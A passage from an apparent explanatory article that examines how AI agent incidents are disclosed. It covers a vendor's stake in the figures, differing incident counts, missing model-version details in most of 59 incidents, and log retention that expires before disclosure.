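Manifold has an interest in these figures because poor disclosure makes its products look more necessary. It sells tools for detecting and responding to the actions of AI agents, as SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) explains. It also decided what counts as full disclosure. The number of incidents also depends on who is counting. In the TechRadar piece, Mitiga's co-founder counts about 30 incidents disclosed by four large developers between July and October, and more than 80 in his own tally of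 lab reports and documented cases.

The 24% measures what companies published, which may be less than they knew. Some may have withheld the cause for legal or security reasons, while others may have lacked the records to find it. The ledger can't distinguish between these two groups, and better provenance records would help only the second.

The figure for model versions matters more for outside checks, because in roughly 52 of the 59 incidents an independent researcher wouldn't know which model to rerun. The delay makes this worse. By the time of a typical disclosure, logs kept for 30 days have expired and logs kept for 90 days will expire in less than three weeks.
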